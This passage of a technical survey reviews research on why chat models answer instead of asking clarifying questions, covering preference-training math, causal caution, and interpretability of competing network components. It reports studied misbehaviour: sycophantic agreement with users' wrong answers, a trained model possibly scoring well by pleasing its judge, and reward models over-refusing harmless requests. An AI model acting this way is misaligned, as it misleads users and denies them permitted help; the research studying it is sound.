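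Still, Su and Cardie's description of the pattern as "knowing but not showing" overstates how well most of these models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it classified a question as ambiguous, it would have done so for about half of the clear questions. Haiku asked more clarifying questions than any other model, but it asked them just as often about clear questions, so they were not evidence that it had recognised ambiguity. Sonnet was more selective, asking roughly 13 clarifying questions on the ambiguous set and one on the clear set.

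The best evidence for a gap between recognition and behaviour comes from the Wikipedia passages. With them, nine of the ten models got better at recognising ambiguity, and average balanced accuracy across all ten rose from 56% to 60%. Yet the models that had asked clarifying questions most often now asked fewer. Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Not all of the drop was a loss, because Haiku's rate on clear questions fell much further, from 5.4% to 0.5%.

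### Newer models

More recent models also tend to answer before asking what the user means. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A simulated user had one meaning of each AmbigQA question in mind and corrected any answer that assumed another. Opus 4.6 made 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation and GPT-5.4 made 0.81. The models answered first even though the system prompt included an example of a clarifying question.

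How often a model asks for clarification depends heavily on the test, though. GPT-4.1 hardly ever asked in Su and Cardie's study, but it averaged 1.2 rounds of clarifying questions per conversation in the benchmark from *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). That benchmark was designed around clarification, and it includes only questions whose wording is visibly ambiguous and that have no overwhelmingly likely meaning. Either difference might explain why GPT-4.1 asked so much more, but the result suggests that its low rate of asking is not fixed.

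Models also differ in how often they ask questions when they work as agents on long tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the user something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *LHAW* (2026) reports needless questions in 38% of the trials where GPT-5.2 asked anything, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't closely fit the general tendency to answer at once in this kind of work.

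*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that, on vague programming tasks, thinking tokens could improve the code but did not make models ask more clarifying questions, even though thinking gives a model a chance to notice the ambiguity before it replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with thinking on.

### When a question is not the best reply

All of this assumes that the model should have asked a clarifying question. Asking helps only if the model can use the reply, and often it can't because it lacks the knowledge to answer any version of the user's question.

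Baan and colleagues measured how much a perfect clarifying question could improve accuracy. They replaced each ambiguous question with a rewrite that stated the intended meaning, as if the user had already clarified it. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 33.7%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has more factual knowledge, rose from 59.1% to 68.7%. Only 58.5% of the questions were ambiguous, so the gain on those was about one point for Qwen3 8B and about 16 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By default, the six models in the study asked for clarification or declined to answer only 3% of the time. The weaker ones would have gained little from asking more often and needed instead to say "I don't know".

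Their own method, belief-augmented generation, lets a model choose between asking, declining and answering. The model produces ten answers to the question, then sees all ten in a new prompt. If the answers address different meanings of the question, it should ask which meaning the user intended. If they contradict each other on the facts, it should decline, and if they mostly agree, it should answer.

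Accuracy rose by 18.5 points on average with the best prompt for each model and a second round of the same procedure after any clarification. Accuracy here excludes the questions a model declined, so a model can raise it by declining the hard ones. For the Qwen3 models, declining accounted for most of the gain.

The models were poor at telling whether a question was ambiguous or they just didn't know the answer. Of the questions Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to clarify, 64% were ambiguous, compared with 54% of those it answered directly. Some models also invented ambiguities. When their ten answers named different actors for the same film role, they attributed the disagreement to multiple adaptations that did not exist. A model may therefore ask "Which version of *Annie* do you mean?" even if it doesn't know who was in any of the three films.

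Even when a model knows the answers, it may do better to guess what the user means than to ask. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to clarify every ambiguity before answering, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But accuracy dropped from 63.5% to 59.8%, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, so it was quicker to answer and let the user object. Many of the extra questions repeated earlier ones or concerned things the user didn't care about.

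That only works if the user notices that the answer addressed the wrong meaning. The simulated user always did, but a real user who has the 2014 film in mind may read that Aileen Quinn played Annie and believe it.

### Training a model to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, did this with a version of Qwen2.5 that has seven billion weights. They took questions with known answers and had a language model remove details that the answer depends on. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain became a question about a patient with chest pain. Another model played the user, revealed a missing detail only if the trainee asked for it, and graded each turn:

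| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answered before the last turn | −2 |
| Asked about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asked about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asked about all of them | 1 |
| Gave a correct answer on the last turn | 1 |
| Gave a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Still asking on the last turn | −2 |

On 400 test conversations from AskBench, the paper's own benchmark, the model obtained every missing detail before 68% of its final answers, up from 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 did so before about 12% of theirs. The model's accuracy rose from 33% to 62%.

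Learning to ask probably accounts for only part of that gain in accuracy. The trained model's score also rose from 65% to 94% on complete medical exam questions, where it had nothing to ask about. The same judge model graded both the training and the test, so the trained model may also have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly.

The training also made the model ask needless questions about some tasks that were already clear. Zhao and colleagues also tested the model on IN3, a separate collection of vague and clear tasks. The original model answered all of the clear tasks without asking anything, while the trained one did so for 62.5%. All the reported figures for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there were probably only eight such tasks, with the trained model asking needlessly on three.

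Eight tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the reward scheme makes an effect likely. Every training prompt of this kind had something missing, so answering immediately was never right, and even a pointless clarifying question lost fewer points.

### Causal caution in business advice

Suppose a consulting firm introduces AI tools and its staff then write reports 40% faster. The tools may be responsible, but the firm may also have reorganised its work at the same time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) presents six scenarios like this about companies adopting AI, all with data too weak to show that AI caused the improvement.

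Each scenario had two prompts, both in Japanese. The academic one presented the data and asked whether they showed a causal effect, while the practical one asked for management advice. Each of four models answered every prompt ten times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 480 replies.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored the replies from 0 to 3:

- 0: the reply treats the correlation as causal, with no reservation.
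- 1: it adds a vague reservation, such as "for reference only".
- 2: it names a specific alternative explanation, such as another change at the same time.
- 3: it spells out what a causal conclusion would need, such as a control group.

A score of 2 or more counted as keeping causal caution. Because Opus 4.7 was also one of the models being tested, Okumura scored 50 of its replies without seeing the automatic scores. The two sets of scores agreed on 90% of those replies.

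The models were cautious about causal claims in 91.7% to 100% of replies to academic prompts but in only 6.7% to 18.3% of replies to practical ones. Okumura attributes the drop to a tendency to be helpful, which suppresses caution when a user wants something to act on. A simpler explanation may be that five of the six practical prompts left out the data.

In one academic prompt, for instance, a think tank produces 30% more reports after adopting AI. In the practical version, the user's supervisor has ordered the whole department to adopt AI, and the user asks for an implementation plan without mentioning the think tank. A good adviser might still warn that the benefits are uncertain, but the prompt contains no correlation for the model to be cautious about. The table separates the one practical prompt that repeated the data from its academic version from the other five.

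| Model | Academic | Practical, with data | Practical, without data | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 56 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 50 | 59 of 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 60 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 of 60 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 44 of 60 |

Three of the models stayed cautious every time when given the data. Only Gemini's result hints at a real loss of caution, and it is based on ten replies.

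The practical prompt that repeated its data also asked a more open question, "How should we judge this?", while the others asked how to carry out or defend a decision. Okumura attributes the surviving caution to that question, which may be part of the explanation. Adding the data to the other five prompts would show whether the data also contributed.

### Did the request reveal the caution or dictate it?

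In a second experiment, Okumura collected new replies to the practical prompts and followed each with the request "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." When the first reply had lacked caution, the second was cautious in between 71.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 100% (GPT-5.5) of cases. The last column of the table counts all 60 second replies from each model, including those that followed an already cautious first reply.

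Okumura concludes that the practical prompts suppressed the models' caution, since the academic prompts had already shown that the models were capable of it. But the academic prompts also told the models to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". So in both cases where the models were reliably cautious, the user had just asked for a causal analysis, and the scoring gave points for things a causal analysis normally includes.

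Okumura points out that the request to reconsider does not name confounding or any other specific problem. Naming one is hardly necessary, because a model that has to discuss causal relationships in business will probably bring up alternative explanations, however it judged the evidence the first time. The word "reconsider" also hints that the first reply was wrong.

The experiment lacks a case with strong evidence. For example, if the consulting firm gave the AI tools to a randomly chosen half of its 1,000 staff, and that half then wrote reports 40% faster than the rest, the causal conclusion would be justified. A model that dropped it when asked to reconsider would be making a mistake.

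All six of Okumura's scenarios had weak evidence, so a model that objected to every causal claim would have scored 100%. If the request also produced caution in 90% of cases with strong evidence, compared with 95% of weak ones, the model would mostly have been following the request whatever the evidence. A rate of only 10% in strong cases would show that the request had brought out a judgement about the evidence. *T3* (2026), a benchmark of causal judgement, measures sensitivity and specificity separately, so a model that objects to every claim can't do well on both.

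Changing the request would also help. If "Please think about it again" restored the caution, the caution could not be due to the request's causal wording. Okumura lists such weaker wordings among the things still to test, along with putting the practical prompt and the request into one message in a new conversation. This second test would separate the effect of the request from the effect of having an earlier reply to criticise.

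Even if the models passed all of these tests, researchers would have to examine the models' internal states to find out whether they had noticed the weak evidence while writing their first replies.

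## How preference training makes one tendency outweigh another

Preference training is an obvious possible cause when a chat model could have asked what the user meant but answered immediately. Even a mild preference among the people who judge its replies can have a very large effect on the model.

### Balancing reward against change

In RLHF, the reward model gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). A chat model that trained only to get high scores might learn to exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximises

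average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p stands for the probabilities of the model in training, p_ref for those of the reference model, and β for the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ p_ref) = Σ p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) )

The sum runs over all possible replies. It is zero when both models give every reply the same probability, and large when the trained model often writes replies that the reference model would rarely write.

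To find the best p, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from reply b to reply a. For each unit moved, the average reward changes by r(a) − r(b), while the KL divergence changes by log(p(a)/p_ref(a)) − log(p(b)/p_ref(b)). At the optimum no such move can help, so the gain in reward must equal the extra penalty:

r(a) − r(b) = β × [ log(p(a)/p_ref(a)) − log(p(b)/p_ref(b)) ]

Rearranging this gives the odds of one reply against the other:

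p(a)/p(b) = p_ref(a)/p_ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

Since this holds for every pair of replies, p(y|x) must be proportional to p_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). *EXACT* (2026) derives the same result with calculus. DPO has the same optimum. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common RLHF algorithm) approaches this optimum by trial and error, whereas DPO builds the formula into its training objective.

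### A behaviour that almost disappears

Suppose that before preference training, a model responds to "Who played Annie?" with a clarifying question 30% of the time and with an answer 70% of the time. The reward model scores the answer 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.) After training, the odds of asking are

(0.3/0.7) × exp(−0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.43/148 ≈ 0.003

The odds of a request for clarification have fallen by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the model now produces one about 0.3% of the time. A user would have to ask the same question about 350 times, on average, to see one.

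Only the reward gap divided by β matters, and its effect is exponential. With a gap of 0.1, the model would still ask in 14% of its replies, but with a gap of 1 it would ask in about one in 50,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that when β is as low as 0.001, the optimal model gives practically the same reply every time.

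Training can also promote a rare reply. If a reply starts at 1% and earns 0.5 more than everything else, it ends at 60%.

The formula never reduces a probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimum does too. A researcher who sampled 1,000 replies in the example would therefore still have about a 94% chance of seeing the clarifying question at least once.

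### Where real training departs from the formula

In practice, the penalty does little to stop the rate of asking from falling from 0.3% to zero. Reducing the rate from 30% to 0.3% raises the average reward by 0.149 and the penalty by 0.034. Stopping at 1%, or never asking, would leave the reward minus the penalty less than 0.001 below its maximum, so a real training run could easily end at either.

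The derivation also assumes that the model can set the probability of every reply to every prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all of them, so learning to answer film questions immediately might also make it ask fewer clarifying questions about medical ones. Limited networks can end up far from the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple models, which predict each token from the one before, to produce valid sequences. With a weak penalty, nearly all their output became valid but much less varied, although other settings of the same simple model came much closer to the ideal mix.

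Software also often applies the penalty incorrectly. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analysed four ways of applying it and found that only one pushes the model in the right direction on average. Another has no effect on average. The version that the popular algorithm GRPO uses doesn't optimise the intended objective either. Their experiments were mostly on mathematics with checkable answers, where developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty altogether, according to *Lecture 10*, Lambert's 2026 lecture on these methods.

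Developers may also train in several rounds, using the model from each round as the reference for the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. In the Annie example, two rounds would cut the odds of asking by a factor of 22,000.

### What raters reward

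It doesn't take a strong preference among raters to produce a reward gap of 0.5. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer reply a to reply b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A gap of 0.5 means 62% of raters prefer the direct answer. The other 38% prefer the clarifying question, yet the trained model asks it 0.3% of the time, a figure that changes if a developer rescales the scores. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and shows that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

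Herlihy, Neville and colleagues suggested in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) that raters prefer direct answers over clarifying questions because they usually judge a single reply. A clarifying question helps only in the next turn, which the rater never sees, so even a wrong or rambling answer may look more helpful. The researchers estimated that more than 23% of 600 real requests to a chatbot lacked something important, and GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly. That fits their explanation, but they did not test it by training a model on ratings of whole conversations.

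Raters can also favour agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts.

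A model then wrote several replies to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward score was kept. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The overall effect of training on such a reward therefore depends on the mix of prompts. The reward favoured correction on most of these prompts, yet a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

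### Answering and refusing inside a reward model

Developers often want a reward model to favour replies that are both helpful and harmless, and these goals conflict when a request might be dangerous. For *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on human judgements of helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They report that the models trained on both goals often did worse than those trained on only one.

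One test of reward models, XSTest, contains requests that a model should refuse and others that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. The reward model has to score a refusal higher for the first kind and an answer higher for the second.

| Training goal | Correct when refusal is right | Correct when answering is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52% |
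| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75% |

Each specialist beats the mixed model on one kind of request, but only because it favours the same reply almost every time. Only the mixed models distinguish the two kinds of request reasonably well. Combining the goals lowered performance elsewhere, such as on tests where a reply looks helpful but ignores the instruction.

Tanwar and Anatasova then looked for the neurons (single units in the network) behind these preferences. They picked the 10% most active on the relevant training data and set their output to zero. In the harmlessness models, accuracy fell by 12 points on average on safety tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness models, it fell by 7 points on helpfulness tests and rose by about 5 on safety tests. They conclude that these neurons promote one goal while often suppressing the other.

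General damage to the models could explain part of this result. On XSTest, removing the neurons lowered the harmlessness models' scores from 98.7% to 71.2% on requests they should refuse, and raised them from 5.8% to 32.8% on requests they should answer. The helpfulness models' scores also moved towards 50% on both kinds of request. Random guessing would score 50%, so any damage that made the scores noisier would have lowered the high ones and raised the low ones. The chosen neurons did matter more than randomly chosen ones, but the result doesn't show that they work against the other goal.

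About half of the important neurons were the same in the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with 30% by chance. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered safety scores by 10 points and helpfulness scores by 4.4, while removing those linked to only one goal lowered scores by about a point or less. The shared group was roughly twice as large as either single-goal group, which may account for some of the difference.

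Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on the safety tests, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On the helpfulness tests it was −0.04, which shows no clear conflict. At least on the safety tests, helpfulness and safety appear to compete for the same neurons in these small networks, and the score that trains the chat model is already a compromise between them.

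### Doing more than the user asked

A chat model may also learn to say too much, because raters notice a missing detail more easily than an unnecessary one. Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, asked whether users can still reduce this habit with an instruction.

Han trained three versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same 240 Chinese prompts but with different example replies. The baseline version was trained on proportionate replies, the thorough version on replies with added context and extra help, and the minimal version on replies that gave only the minimum. Han then gave all three versions 50 new prompts with instructions to limit the reply. The table shows the average reply length in Chinese characters.

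| Version | "Enough, but don't ramble" | "Only what I asked" | "No unrequested help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.4 | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| Thorough | 33.8 | 40.4 | 28.6 |
| Minimal | 28.7 | 27.3 | 27.0 |

The column headings paraphrase the instructions. When told to keep to the request, the thorough version wrote 18 more characters than the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32. For unrequested help, the gap was 4.5 characters, with an interval that included zero.

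Han concludes that the habit of doing too much is harder to suppress. The thorough version clearly didn't follow instructions well. In a smaller test, it averaged 87 characters when told to be minimal and 75 when the prompt invited a broader answer. But the baseline version didn't get shorter on request either, and wrote 26 and 23 characters in the same conditions. Because its answers were already short, the comparison can't show that its habits were easier to suppress.

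A different test gives better evidence that the thorough version had trouble stopping. Han started each reply with a sufficient answer and let the model continue. Among versions built on a larger Qwen model with seven billion weights, the baseline stopped immediately in 49 of 100 cases, the minimal version in 71, and the thorough version in only 3. The thorough version's training examples were longer, though, so it may just have learned to write replies of a certain length.

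All three versions came from supervised fine-tuning, so a habit like this can form without preference training. When Han added training on preference pairs that favoured fuller replies, the baseline version also became wordier, but less than it did after further supervised training on thorough replies. Preference pairs that favoured brevity cut the thorough version's replies to about 13 characters when it was told to keep to the request.

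Other habits were easier to suppress. Han trained one version to use emoji and another to ask clarifying questions before answering. When told to limit their replies, the first used no emoji in 36 replies and the second asked no questions in 36. The emoji result may not be informative, because the first version also used none in its 12 other replies and may never have learned the habit. The result for questions is more relevant, because it suggests that an instruction to keep the reply narrow can also stop a model from asking what the user meant.

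Han also tested six existing models with instructions to leave out caveats, next steps or moral comments. GPT-5.1 fully followed the instruction to add no extra caveats in 10 of 12 cases and the instruction to add no next steps in 14 of 16. An older DeepSeek model with seven billion weights did so in 4 of 12 and 4 of 16. Some models can therefore suppress the tendency to do more than the user asked quite well, even if it is harder to suppress than other tendencies.

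### Is preference training to blame?

In 2023 and early 2024, users complained that ChatGPT wrote rhyming verse even when asked for a poem without rhymes, though it could correctly point out which words rhymed. The critics blamed RLHF because davinci-002, an OpenAI model without chat training, wrote an unrhymed poem from a similar prompt. Raters may have marked down unrhymed poems, or the model may have learned that conventional verse was a safe way to get a good rating. OpenAI never explained the behaviour. ChatGPT got better at the task during 2024, and the leading models now generally write unrhymed verse when asked.

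The comparison with davinci-002 suggests that something after pretraining was responsible, but it can't separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning. (The two models also differed in other ways.)

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by testing three open models for sycophancy after each training stage. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how often it flattered or shielded the user when giving personal advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies after each stage.

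| Test | Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
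| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. In every case, the model's score before preference training was already at least 92% of its later score. The biggest increases came during supervised fine-tuning, when scores on personal advice rose by 27 to 35 points. Olmo 3's agreement with opinions rose most in its last training stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

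Percentage points can understate a change when a score is already high. Tülu 3's agreement with opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, which doubled the odds of agreeing. No other model's odds rose as much during preference training on any of the tests, but a doubling is much smaller than the factor of 148 in the Annie example. For sycophancy in these models, preference training did not overwhelm the other tendency, though in principle it could have.

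Yang and colleagues also looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal state that was associated with sycophancy, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Supervised and preference data scored about the same per example, and the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples. However, in preference training a model learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected replies, so the average score of the data doesn't reliably indicate its effect. In all three models, the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones, which suggests that these preferences favoured sycophancy somewhat.

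Preferences may also have influenced the models indirectly. Much of the supervised data came from more advanced chat models that had already had preference training. If those models flattered users because raters had rewarded flattery, the smaller models could have learned it by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their three models are also small, and all were trained with DPO or a similar method, while Shapira and colleagues found an increase after PPO.

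Supervised fine-tuning could also explain why chat models ask so few clarifying questions, though the result for sycophancy doesn't settle this. If the assistant answers at once in nearly all the example conversations, the model will rarely ask even before preference training starts. If asking and answering then earned the same reward, preference training would leave that rate unchanged, because two replies with equal reward keep the odds they had in the reference model, as GX-Chen and colleagues note. Judges would have to prefer the question for the model to ask more often.

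## Strength: how opposing effects produce one choice

A model's tendencies compete through the next-token logits, regardless of how the model acquired them. The strength of a tendency is its effect on the logit margin between the desired continuation and the alternative.

Suppose a model is about to reply to "Who played Annie?" Everything in the network that favours a clarifying question raises the margin of "Which" over "Aileen" by 2.0, and everything that favours a direct answer lowers it by 2.6. (Both numbers are invented.) The margin is then

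2.0 − 2.6 = −0.6

If no other token has a chance, the probability of the clarifying question at temperature T is

1 / (1 + exp(0.6/T))

This comes to 35% at a temperature of 1 and 5% at a temperature of 0.2. Under greedy decoding the model never asks.

Effects of +20.0 and −20.6 would produce the same replies as any other pair that sums to −0.6, so only the net effect can be inferred from the replies. When the net effect is small, a slight change in either side can greatly change how the model replies. Here, under greedy decoding, adding 0.7 in favour of the question would take the model from never asking it to always asking it.

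### Why real effects do not simply add up

The two effects in the example are additive by definition. In a real network, removing two components together can change the logits much more or much less than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately, because later components depend on earlier ones and the network rescales the whole residual stream before it computes the logits.

In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, in particular help the model write the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the margin of "Mary" over "John" is normally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing both groups does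 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual patching score for one component also includes its interaction with the rest of the network. Such scores therefore may not predict the effect of patching several components at once. In the same GPT-2 task, replacing the output of all 144 heads lowered the margin less than replacing only the 26 heads most involved in the task.

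### Mapping support and opposition

Zhang and colleagues looked for opposing effects with a method called Residual Competition Maps. One of their tests used ConFiQA, a set of questions with passages that contradict what a model probably learned in training. The desired behaviour is to give the answer in the passage. For example, when the question is who owns Arsenal Football Club, the answer in the passage is Kering, while the answer from training is Kroenke Sports & Entertainment.

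The method has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and measure how strongly it favours the passage's answer over the remembered one.
2. Set the output of one attention layer to zero, let the later layers recompute, and measure again.
3. Subtract the second measurement from the first. A positive result means the layer supports the passage's answer, and a negative one means it works against it.
4. Restore that layer and repeat the test with the next.

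The measurement scores each answer by comparing each of its tokens with that token's strongest competitor and averaging the results. It then subtracts the remembered answer's score from the score of the passage's answer. For one-token answers, the difference is between one and two times the ordinary margin.

On the Arsenal question, Llama 3 8B answered "Kering". Layer 30 had an effect of 1.8 in favour of that answer, while layer 1 had an effect of 6.8 against it. The desired answer can therefore appear even when a layer has a large effect against it.

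Zhang and colleagues tested all 32 attention layers on 300 ConFiQA inputs. On 283 of them, at least one layer had an effect above +0.5 and at least one another had one below −0.5. This does not necessarily mean that conflict is widespread, because 32 layers give many chances to find a large effect in each direction. If every layer independently had a 10% chance of a large positive effect and a 10% chance of a large negative one, about 93% of inputs would meet the criterion.

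They ran similar tests on two other tasks, using individual heads instead of whole layers.

| Task | Desired output | Components tested | Threshold | Inputs with effects in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | The passage's answer | 32 layers | 0.5 | 283 of 300 |
| IMDb | A positive continuation of a film review | 160 heads | 0.01 | 28 of 300 |
| TL;DR | The summary that people preferred | 128 heads | 0.02 | 289 of 300 |

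The thresholds are in different units, so the counts don't show which task has the most competition. But opposition on IMDb was weak. The sentiment score runs from −1 to 1, and only 3 inputs had effects beyond 0.1 in both directions. No head had an average effect clearly below zero.

In the ConFiQA test, layer 14 had an average effect of only +0.07, but it pushed the model towards the passage's answer by more than 0.5 on 40% of inputs and away from it by more than 0.5 on 29%. A layer's average effect can therefore be near zero even when its effects on individual inputs are large, because they cancel out.

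### Outweighed but not removed

Zhang and colleagues repeated the ConFiQA test on a version of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained with DPO to follow the passage. On a separate set of questions, this version included the passage's answer in 89% of its replies, up from 59%.

DPO made the desired answer much more common without removing the layers' effects against it. It changed a layer's effect on a given input by 1.00 on average, and 8 of the 32 layers changed the sign of their average effect. After DPO, 11 layers still had a negative average effect. Eight of these were clearly negative, compared with 4 in the original model.

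This resembles the KL-regularised optimum, where a rival reply becomes rare but never impossible, though that formula does not predict how individual layers behave. A layer that opposes the passage's answer both before and after training may do so for different reasons each time, because each layer contains many attention heads and DPO can change all of them.

### What a negative effect can mean

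A negative effect shows that the desired answer does better without a component, but not that the component promotes the rival answer. Layer 1, for instance, comes so early that removing it probably disrupts how the network processes the whole prompt, which may happen to hurt the remembered answer more.

Some components also seem to dampen whatever signal they receive. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers gradually shifted these neurons from their normal activity towards their activity on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and measured how 81 later components responded.

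Of those components, 52 reliably shifted in the opposite direction to the core neurons and 16 shifted in the same direction. The researchers had picked components associated with words about truth, so the ratio may not hold for other components. In Gemma 2 9B, one of the opposing components normally reduced support for the correct verdict by 2.1. When the researchers pushed the core neurons far enough towards the wrong verdict, this component supported the correct one by 3.9. Ablating it only under normal conditions would have made it look like part of a tendency to give the wrong answer.

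Ahmad and colleagues apply this explanation to the GPT-2 heads that compensate when others are missing. Gong and colleagues describe these backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Of the ten heads Ahmad and colleagues could test in that task, seven already worked against the main signal in the normal model. On their account, removing the main heads releases this opposition rather than switching anything on. They also note that setting a component to zero removes a different amount of the relevant signal on each input, so the effects Zhang and colleagues report may not be comparable across questions.

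Opposition is also common in ordinary predictions. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured contributions to the predicted token in 18 models and found that those against it were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Oskin attributes most of this opposition to the network keeping its internal state organised rather than to a rival prediction. The measurement also considers only one token's logit, so a component that lowers the logits of "Which" and "Aileen" equally counts as opposing either of them, even though it doesn't affect the choice between them.

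Competition would have stronger support if removing an opposing component made the desired answer appear. Zhang and colleagues found such cases by removing a single head from layer 17 of Llama 3. In one case, the passage given to the model wrongly named Tim Story as the director of the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes*, which Tim Burton directed. The intact model denied the passage's claim and named Burton. Without the head, the model answered that, according to the text, the director was Tim Story. The researchers selected ten clear examples after testing 866 questions, so the examples show that one head can decide an answer, but not how often it does.

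The maps also helped locate heads useful for controlling the model. Zhang and colleagues used them to choose eight heads and trained a small fixed addition to the output of each. Llama 3 then included the passage's answer in 79% of its replies, compared with 62% to 66% for three random selections of heads. Qwen2.5 14B did so in 84%, compared with 61% to 75% for random selections. Choosing heads with linear probes instead of the maps worked better in Llama 3 (86%) but worse in Qwen (75%).

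### Forbidding the right answer

Researchers can also use an instruction to create a conflict deliberately. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 7B Chat to answer truthfully in a single word but never to use a forbidden word. The model then had to complete facts such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". Forbidding "California" ruled out the right answer, while forbidding "Florida" did not.

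Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, equivalent to lowering its logit by about 7. The researchers kept only facts for which the odds fell at least a hundredfold, so the average doesn't measure how reliably the model follows such instructions.

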